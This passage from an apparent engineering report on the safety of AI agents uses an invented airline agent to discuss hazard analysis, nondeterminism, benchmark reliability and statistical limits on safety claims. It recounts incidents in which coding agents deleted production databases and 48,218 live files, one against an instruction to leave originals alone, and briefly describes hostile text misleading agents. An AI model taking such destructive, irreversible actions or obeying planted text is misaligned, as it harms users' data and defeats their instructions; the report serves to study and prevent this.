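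Accounts differ about which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it was an AWS key, a key for Amazon's cloud service. His article draws on an interview with the head of a security vendor. Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), and the founder's post both identify the credential as a Railway token. Both also print the same command, addressed to Railway's servers, so the AWS key is almost certainly a mistake.

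The founder and the host disagree about what kinds of token Railway offered. Crane had created this one to manage web domains, and he writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one covered the whole account, but he concedes that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious. The dispute hardly matters for a hazard analysis, because in both versions the token in the file could delete the production volume.

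Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane, writing before the data was recovered, said that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, and that he had to restore a copy three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite for disasters. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete, but rental customers had already turned up on Saturday morning to collect cars for which the companies had no reservations.

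An analyst would have missed this outcome by listing only what the staging task required, but would have found it by searching the developer's machine for credentials and checking what each one could do. Discovering that a token for managing domains could delete a database would have taken some persistence. The effect of the command itself was already known. On 13 April another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume by mistake, with no agent involved. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent, as the documentation noted.

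This hazard might have been hard to identify with FMEA, because Railway's interface did not malfunction. It carried out a valid command sent with a valid token, as it would have for any script. Railway has since introduced a 48-hour delay before such deletions become final.

### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

In July, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and asked it to rework some comparison pages. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems in the database. Antipov (2026) retells the story from the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

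The destructive command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a toolkit for managing databases, and this command compares two versions of a database's structure. To do so, it can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved migrations, the instructions for creating the tables. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from outdated migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two were lost entirely because the outdated migrations did not include them. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources, but the site still needed rebuilding.

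An analyst reviewing a list of commands could easily have missed this one, because "diff" sounds like it only reads data and the danger lies in one option. It is much easier to find the hazard by starting from the permission. The database credential allowed its holder to empty every table, and an analyst could have written that down without knowing about shadow databases.

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that deletions of this kind are failures of tools, not agents. He was promoting a new version of the product, but he has a point, because an option that erases whatever database it is given is also a hazard to a tired human. Prisma says that when version 6.15 detects an agent, it blocks the most destructive commands until a human consents. This safeguard covers only commands that someone has already recognised as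 destructive.

Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) described a similar confusion between live and disposable systems. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and its database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat the live system as a set of duplicates to clean up. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data.

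### 48,218 files, September 2026

Another developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case the developer's working files.

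The agent ran a script it had written itself to clear the old environment, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. The script followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds and traces the story to a now-deleted Reddit post.

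Developers normally recover from such accidents with Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Here the deletion also destroyed Git's stored copies, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable and reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

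No list of calls drawn up in advance could have included the script, because the agent had not written it yet. "Delete the files in the test folder" would have looked safe on any such list. But the agent evidently had permission to delete the working files and the Git data, and an analyst listing permissions would have recorded both. The instruction to leave the originals alone would not have changed that list, because it did not restrict the agent's permissions, just as the code freeze had not restricted the Replit agent's.

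### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished season of *The Challenge*, and that the agent had deleted everything. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

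TV4 then investigated and found human error with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could recut the season, and the premiere moved to 2027.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody had reported what the supposed agent was doing on the server, so there is no agent task to analyse. Its exact permissions and the destructive command are also unknown. The incident should not count as an agent failure, because the claim that an agent was involved rests on unnamed sources, while TV4's version is backed by a named programme director and an investigation. A permission list would still have been useful, because it would have shown that someone's account could delete the only finished edit, which is a hazard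 whether a person or a program uses the account.

### The airline's list

Starting from permissions would have caught the four incidents that involved agents, whereas a list of expected calls would probably have missed at least two of them. This success is a little less impressive than it sounds, since "this account can delete everything" covers every possible deletion. The method also doesn't estimate likelihood, and on a large system it will produce hundreds of lines about things that never happen. It is useful because the airline can go through the lines and determine whether the agent needs each permission at all.

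For the service agent, the analyst would begin with the systems and permissions that the tools rely on. The database account that the cancellation tool uses may be able to delete any row in any table, although cancelling a booking only requires a change of status. The machine that runs the agent's program may hold a credential that a developer left there for another purpose, and that credential may also be able to delete the backups. The test system may be connected to the live database. An FMEA confined to the descriptions of the four tools would miss these hazards because the descriptions do not mention them.

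The list is little help with permissions the agent needs to keep. The rebooking tool exists to change the flight on a booking, so "can change the flight on any booking" only describes what the tool is for. The four agent incidents don't show how well an analyst would anticipate data corruption that goes unnoticed, because all four were deletions, which people notice quickly and newspapers like to report.

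Suppose a replacement flight leaves at half past midnight on Saturday, and everyone at the airline calls it Friday's night flight. The agent rebooks 180 passengers onto the flight with the same number that leaves 24 hours earlier. Each call is well formed, is within the agent's permissions and changes only one booking. An analyst could find this hazard by asking when a rebooking is unsafe, provided someone present knows about flights that leave just after midnight. The resulting requirement applies to the whole series of calls. If the agent moves more than, say, twenty passengers from one withdrawn flight, the guard must compare their new flight and date with the replacement that the operations department has scheduled.

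## Why an agent's failures are hard to list in advance

The airline's hazard list describes effects, such as a season of cancelled bookings. Engineers also want to know the causes, because a cause may have a known frequency or remedy. IEC 61508 divides failures by cause into random hardware failures and systematic failures, which engineers handle differently, but an agent's errors have features of both.

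### Random and systematic failures

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as wear on a relay's contacts. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the average failure rate across many relays is steady. If 1,000 relays run for ten years and 20 of them fail, the rate is 0.002 failures per relay per year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers can use that rate to calculate how dependable the whole safety function will be, how often to test it and whether a second relay is worth fitting.

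A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. For example, the airline's cancellation tool cancels the whole season whenever a call lacks a date, and a second copy would do the same. Engineers look for such faults with specifications, reviews and tests, then correct the code and check the correction. According to TR 5469, functional safety focused on random hardware failures until engineers began to build safety functions in software, and then shifted towards systematic failures.

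Suppose that staff ask the agent 1,000 times to cancel Friday's flight 214, and three of its calls lack the date. These errors don't come from wear, as a mechanical part's failures can, and their rate holds only for that wording, that version of the model and the airline's current instructions. One extra sentence in the instructions might reduce the number of errors to zero or raise it to fifty.

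The error comes from training, so it is systematic under the IEC's definition. Classifying it this way helps much less than usual, though, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The supplier can retrain the model, or the airline can reword its instructions, but either change may also alter how the agent handles refunds. Because data shape a learned system's behaviour more than a specification does, TR 5469 extends the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures. The processors that run the model can still fail at random, but engineers can treat those failures as they would in any other computer.

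### Why the same request can produce different calls

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same request often gives different calls even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the call should be the same every time.

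Rounding is one reason an agent's failures are hard to list in advance. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

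The same request can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet moments, because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. The variation is often blamed instead on a chip's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines shows that this explanation is mostly wrong, because the calculations that produce a model's output rarely work that way, and repeating them on exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same numbers.

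The effect is easy to see in long answers. In the company's test, 1,000 identical prompts at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, according to a forum summary that is also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results made all 1,000 completions identical, but a run that had taken 26 seconds then took 42. The differences can also change whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of chips, even though the software always chose the most probable token.

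A test on a quiet evening therefore doesn't run quite the same arithmetic as the airline's service on a busy morning, and engineers who replay a logged request may not see the failure again. Using slower, repeatable calculations would solve the replay problem.

A perfectly repeatable model always gives the same output for the same input, but similar inputs can still produce very different outputs. It could handle "Cancel Friday's 214" correctly every time, yet leave out the date every time it receives "214 isn't running on Friday, please clear it." TR 5469 similarly notes that in a complex environment, a deterministic model can look probabilistic because nobody can check its response to every possible state.

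### The verification problems in TR 5469

TR 5469 lists five reasons why engineers find learned systems hard to verify. The most basic is that nobody writes a specification in advance. The programmer of the cancellation tool worked from a document, and a tester can check the tool against it line by line. The model's supplier chose training data, which only implies what the model should do with a cancellation. The airline can write instructions for the agent, but the model receives them as input and was not built from them.

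Without a specification, even a tester watching the agent may not know whether it has done the right thing. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that several responses to a request may be equally acceptable, and that what is acceptable can depend on who is asking. If a passenger whose flight was cancelled writes "please sort out Friday", a new seat and a refund could both be correct. A test will report false failures if it accepts only one of these, but if it accepts anything plausible, it could pass an agent that books 180 people onto a flight on the wrong night.

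Fixing one failure can also cause others. In conventional safety software, engineers attach one or more mitigations to each hazard and design them not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. Fixes made through training data can't be separated this way. Suppose the supplier adds thousands of examples in which every cancellation call includes a date. The agent may then leave out fewer dates, but it may also have learned that a call always needs one, and make up a date when the passenger hasn't given it. A made-up date is harder for a guard to detect than a missing one. Retesting only how the agent handles dates would not be enough, because the new examples could have affected anything else it does.

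Test coverage is weak for a related reason. Software testers normally design some tests from the description of the problem and others from the structure of the code, which matches the problem to some degree. The cancellation tool's code has one branch for calls with a date and another for calls without one, so a tester who runs every branch will find the fault. A model has no branch for missing dates and processes almost every request through the same long series of multiplications, so running all of its code shows very little.

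Testers can still derive tests from the tasks an agent must handle, but there are many possible cases. Ten kinds of request, twenty fare types, five booking states and six languages already make 6,000 combinations, before varying the wording or the order in which the passenger mentions things. There is no accepted measure of when such a set of tests is big enough. Huo and colleagues report that developers rely on project-specific judgements. They suggest measuring how well tests cover tool-use patterns, whole sequences of steps and effects on the surrounding systems, instead of lines of code.

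An agent's unpredictability makes each test less informative. When conventional software fails a test, the tester can usually assume a defect. When an agent fails a test that it passed an hour ago, the cause might be a defect, random token selection, a slow server or some combination. The agent may also have made the mistake several steps before the failure, for example by misreading a search result. TR 5469 describes explanations of a model's behaviour as a future solution and recommends a systematic testing process in the meantime.

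The last problem is drift, which can affect an agent even after it passes all its tests. In *data drift*, the requests change. The airline opens a route to Brazil, and passengers begin to write in Portuguese about baggage rules that hardly came up before. In *concept drift*, the right answer to the same request changes. Until last week "Friday's night flight" left at 11:30 p.m. on Friday, and now it leaves at 12:30 a.m. on Saturday. Retraining may fix either problem, but in safety work an update is a large undertaking, and engineers have to plan for it from the start of design.

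TR 5469 also proposes a partial remedy. Engineers take each dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis and check that the test data contain all reasonable variations of it and that the results stay stable when the input varies in ways that shouldn't matter. This would be a good way to test cancellations with missing dates, but it doesn't help with scenarios that the analysts missed.

### Fifteen models under repeated tests

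Some of these problems can be measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench tasks closely resemble the invented airline's service. An agent looks up bookings, issues refunds and cancels flights for simulated passengers, and succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state.

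τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. The other 24 had errors that an earlier study had found, and some of their answer keys even required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks, so the cleaning matters.

The researchers planned five runs of each task, with the temperature at zero wherever they could set it. They also wrote five paraphrases of each task, using the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users make. In other runs, they injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agent's tool calls, or changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the records for violations such as a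 wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

Consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time, is scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completed a task, and averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so consistency has to be read alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The corrected version gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. For example, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

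Consistency matters because two agents with the same accuracy can need different treatment. If one agent always fails on the same tenth of requests, such as group bookings, the airline can send those to staff. If another fails on a different tenth each day, the airline can't tell in advance which requests to send. Consistency has improved slowly across three models tested on the airline tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

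| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency of results | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 93.6% |

Accuracy almost quadrupled in two years, while consistency rose by less than a tenth. The published figures suggest that each of the 26 airline tasks was run three times rather than five, since 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts but no whole number of successes in 130. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. Claude 3 Haiku committed a violation in 50 of its 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. The drop from 50 is real progress, but the difference between four and five is too small to mean anything.

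Agents were less consistent on GAIA's more open tasks. According to Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. This measure also takes account of the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. That could be harmless in a web search, but at the airline a change of order alone can make a safe run dangerous. One of the unsafe calls in the hazard analysis was cancelling a withdrawn flight's bookings before finding the passengers other seats.

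Most agents coped well with injected faults, but many had more trouble with paraphrases. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's accuracy with reworded requests was 87% of its accuracy with the original ones. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy with reworded requests on those tasks, but it lost about 8% when the format of the data changed. Several models did much worse with paraphrases on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to a completely different search.

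An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds in about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence, and recent models, especially Claude models, come much closer to this than older ones. But an agent that states 80% for every task can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find the failures. To test how well confidence separates successes from failures, Rabanser and colleagues compared every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the airline tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. On GAIA, scores have hardly improved, and those of some recent models have declined. If an airline passed only the agent's low-confidence cases to staff, it would still miss many of the agent's mistakes.

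Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model. Rabanser and colleagues describe severe violations as rare, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages can't hide them. None of the figures is an estimate of how often an agent would make a dangerous write. An event that happens once in 10,000 requests would almost certainly not appear in 26 tasks run a few times each.

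The study has other limits. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one version of the software around the model, and another version might give different results. They relied on a language model to find violations, and it can make mistakes. Keeping the temperature at zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in real use. While preparing the final results, the team discovered that agents could find some of GAIA's answers, for example in copies of the test posted online, and blocked three such routes. The tracker covers no model newer than those in the paper and, according to the tracker, the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

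Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs. The most generous scoring method raised this only to about 60%. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding shortcomings, but the small gap between the two scores suggests that most failures on these tasks would have recurred on another attempt.

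Rabanser and colleagues decline to turn their measurements into an engineering failure rate. Such a rate requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of requests and stated operating conditions, and they argue that agents in general have none of these. The airline is in a better position because it has defined a dangerous write, its agent has only four tools, and it can record what passengers ask for. Its remaining difficulty is that next year's mix of requests may differ from the one it records this year.

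### Text written to mislead the agent

A recorded mix of requests doesn't help against people who try to make the agent fail. TR 5469 distinguishes hostile input that breaks the software, which existing security standards cover, from hostile input that leads a model to a wrong output while the software works normally. Existing standards and good practice for conventional software are not sufficient for the second kind. The airline's agent is exposed to this kind through passengers' messages and any other text it reads, such as a note a travel agency has added to a booking.

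The frequency of these failures isn't stable. A relay wears out at about the same rate whatever people intend, but someone who wants to mislead the agent can try different texts, see which ones work and tell others. The airline might record no such failures for a year and then 300 in a week. After it fixes the weakness, the number may fall to zero until somebody finds another. The count depends on how many people are trying, how skilled they are and what they stand to gain, and the agent's past record contains almost no information about these factors.

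The failures are also correlated. A text that misleads the agent once will probably mislead every copy of it, and TR 5469 notes that hostile inputs often work on models with different designs. A backup agent from another supplier may therefore add less protection than a second, independent relay would. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their study, so their figures cover only ordinary variation and accidental faults.

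For the safety case, engineers don't have to estimate this frequency if they assume that the agent will at some point propose the worst call its permissions allow. They can relax the assumption where the attacker and the victim are the same person. TR 5469 says that protection may be unnecessary in some such cases, and a passenger who tricks the agent into cancelling her own booking has mostly harmed herself. But the tool that cancels her booking also accepts a flight number, so the bookings of everyone else on the flight are at risk too.

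### Conventional software also fails at some rate

Conventional software arguably fails probabilistically too. The cancellation tool fails every time a call lacks a date, but such calls arrive irregularly. If one call in 10,000 lacks a date, the tool fails about once in 10,000 calls, and an observer who could not read its code would see much the same pattern as with the agent. Engineers have estimated such rates for decades, and functional safety already makes statistical assumptions about software that is "proven in use", meaning that it has a long enough record of service. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the study of software reliability began with counting defects and estimating failure rates, before it had much theory.

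The objection is correct that chance does not distinguish the two kinds of system. Both fail occasionally as their requests vary, and how often they fail depends on the requests they receive. Rounding and batch sizes add some variation to the agent's behavior, but the supplier could remove it by accepting some trade-offs.

After seeing a failure, engineers can rule out others like it in the cancellation tool but not in the agent. In the tool, they can find the branch that handles missing dates, make it reject the call and read the code to confirm that no call without a date can get past it. This correction removes the whole class of failures, including those from requests that nobody has thought of. With the agent, they can retrain the model or change its instructions and then repeat the 1,000 requests that exposed the problem. If all 1,000 now succeed, the agent has probably improved, but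 no one can read the model to find out whether a slightly reworded request will also succeed.

This is a difference of degree, because large conventional systems also contain faults that no one can find by reading the code, especially timing faults. The difference could also shrink if people learned to explain large language models completely, which would in theory move the models to class I. For now, the airline cannot give an assessor a complete list of the reasons its agent might leave out a date. It can report how often this happens, for a fixed version of the model and a recorded mix of requests.

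## How many safe writes a reliability claim requires

If an agent leaves out a date in three of every 1,000 requests, the airline can estimate the error rate by counting the mistakes. Dangerous writes should be so rare that years pass without one, so the airline has to work out what it can conclude from a record of zero. That conclusion matters most when there is no guard, because the agent alone must then meet the whole safety target.

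### From a clean record to an upper limit

Suppose every write has the same unknown chance *p* of being dangerous, whatever happened before it. The chance that *n* writes in a row are all safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one write in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that all writes are safe is 37% for a run of 1,000 and 5% for a run of 3,000.

To put an upper limit on *p*, engineers find the rate at which the clean run they observed would have had only a 5% chance. Any higher rate would have made that run even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is **3/*n***. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

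At the least strict limit of SIL 1, the agent may make one dangerous write in about 8.3 million. Setting 3/*n* equal to this rate gives 25 million writes without a dangerous one, which would take 34 years at 2,000 writes a day.

| Target (weakest edge) | Dangerous writes per hour | Dangerous writes per write | Clean writes needed | Time at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 million | 34 years |
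| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 250 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 billion | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25 billion | 34,000 years |

As a rule of thumb, if an agent runs for some period without a dangerous write, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that such writes happen less than once per third of that period, on average. After a year without one, the airline can claim that its agent makes a dangerous write less than about once every four months.

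If the agent fails once during the test, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the SIL 1 claim needs 40 million writes, or 54 years. With two failures, it rises to 6.3 and the test takes 72 years. An agent that only just met the target would probably fail the original test, because it would average three dangerous writes in 25 million. Even an agent with a tenth of the target failure rate would have only a 74% chance of passing.

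IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, where the table shows 34,000 years of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the same standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Writes that succeed or fail together

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the writes are independent trials. But one misunderstanding about Friday's night flight could make 180 rebookings wrong at once. If writes came in groups of ten that succeeded or failed together, 25 million writes would amount to 2.5 million trials, and the airline would need 250 million writes to get 25 million trials.

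Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor slightly doubts that tests are independent. In their model, a failure can make failure on the next test more likely. At the extreme, every test gives the same result as the one before. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the first test then has a 99.99% chance of passing the entire series, so a million passed tests are no more evidence of reliability than one.

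In their examples, the assessor considered it 5% likely that the test results were positively correlated. The assessor's confidence that the failure probability was below 10⁻⁴ first rose as clean tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run is unlikely even for a fairly good system with independent tests, whereas a bad system could easily produce one if the tests were all too easy. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean an airline should worry more after each day without failures. But at some point the airline learns more by checking whether its tests are too easy than by running more of them.

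Calls within one conversation also depend on each other. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists calculating failure limits from such dependent records as an open problem.

### A changing agent and changing requests

The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps the same model, instructions and tools for all 34 years. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version makes only 365,000 writes. If none of those writes is dangerous, the airline could claim that the version makes a dangerous write less than once every two months. To claim a lower rate, the airline would have to show that evidence from one version still applies to the next, a problem the certificate has to address.

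The test requests must also resemble those the agent will receive in service. Suppose dangerous writes arise only from calls that name a whole flight. If these calls make up one write in 1,000 during a calm summer and one in 100 during a stormy winter, the rate of dangerous writes rises tenfold without any change to the agent. A summer test of 25 million writes would support a winter claim only a tenth as strong. It would support no claim about the agent's reliability when people deliberately try to mislead it.

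In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models answered harmful requests that they should have refused. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The models were answering questions, not changing database records, but the result suggests that agents should be tested on more than one phrasing of each kind of request.

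### Wrong writes that nobody notices

In the 3/*n* formula, *n* is the number of writes that a person or program has checked. An absence of complaints is much weaker evidence than a clean check. If the airline's checks detect a share *d* of dangerous writes, a clean record limits the rate of detectable dangerous writes to 3/*n* and the rate of all dangerous writes to 3/(*n* × *d*). A SIL 1 claim therefore requires 50 million writes if the checks catch half of the dangerous ones, and 250 million if they catch a tenth.

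For some mistakes, *d* may be zero. Suppose the agent moves everyone on a cancelled flight to the right replacement but drops their requests for wheelchair assistance. The number of passengers is correct, the tool returns a confirmation and the bookings look normal. Airport staff may assume each passenger forgot to ask. The airline could record 25 million "clean" writes and still have no upper limit on the rate of this kind of failure.

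The airline can measure *d* for known kinds of mistake by planting examples in a copy of its records. If its checks find all 50 planted mistakes, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit of 3/50, or 6%, on the share they miss. Allowing for that 6% would raise the SIL 1 requirement from 25 million writes to only about 27 million. The test takes little effort and is worth doing, but it covers only the kinds of mistake that people thought to plant.

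At one minute per write, checking 25 million writes by hand would take staff more than 200 working years, so software has to do most of the checking. It needs information that did not come from the agent, such as the operations department's list of replacement flights. The airline should also wait before counting a write as clean. If mistakes can take a month to be discovered, the last month's 60,000 writes can't be counted yet.

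The definition of a dangerous write leaves out flaws that corrupt many bookings one at a time, so the airline also needs a separate count for them, with its own definition of a failure.

### The limits that Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini found

Two papers from 1993 showed how quickly testing becomes impractical as the target gets stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

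Butler and Finelli applied this conclusion to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they called ultrareliability. The SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ falls in their range of moderate reliability, so their result does not rule out the airline's target. A hundred airlines of the same size using the same agent could collect 25 million writes in about four months. Their combined record would be useful evidence for each airline only if the airlines' passengers, tools and instructions were similar enough.

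Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The airline's agent is such a system, since it makes little more than one write a minute. If a test takes 30 seconds, 25 million tests would take 24 years on one copy of the agent but nine days on 1,000 copies. The airline could therefore run that many tests, but the results would count as evidence only if the simulated bookings and passengers were realistic enough. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than running the test.

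Fixing faults found during the test doesn't remove the limit. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. At the same rate of improvement, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and would wait 340,000 years for the last one to appear. The common bugs appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

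In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software. This is a serious concern when the fix is retraining.

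Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure, as judged by an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is therefore 50%, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion such hours.

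An observer who starts with stronger beliefs can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million hours, the observer must already have thought the chance was about 46% before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs only if they have a scientific foundation, and consider past success with a development method a weak one.

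They think it is more promising to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Testing at that level is practical, since 30,000 demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%. A protective system that acts only on demand is therefore much easier to test than an agent that writes all day.

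### Combining earlier evidence with clean operation

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets engineers use what they knew before a test. A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, so in the conservative version they state only the parts they have evidence for, then use whichever complete prior fits those parts and gives the worst result. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet SIL 3.

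Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss a case in which the assessor states only the probability that the software has no faults. Suppose this probability is one half. If faulty software would have a chance *u* of passing the test so far, it would have a chance *u*² of passing a test twice as long. Once the software has passed the first test, its chance of staying clean for a second period of the same length is (1 + *u*²)/(1 + *u*), which is lowest, at 83%, when *u* ≈ 0.41. After one clean year, the assessor can therefore put the chance of another at 83% or more, compared with 50% for the observer who had no earlier opinion.

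The assessor needs evidence for the one-half probability that the guard is fault-free. For a guard with a few fixed rules, a thorough review might justify it. Nobody can review a large language model that way, and the airline's hazard analysis treats a dangerous call as possible. A single failure also undermines the argument, because the assessor must then rule out fault-free software. The assessor had stated no other belief, so the worst-case chance of any further clean operation drops to zero.

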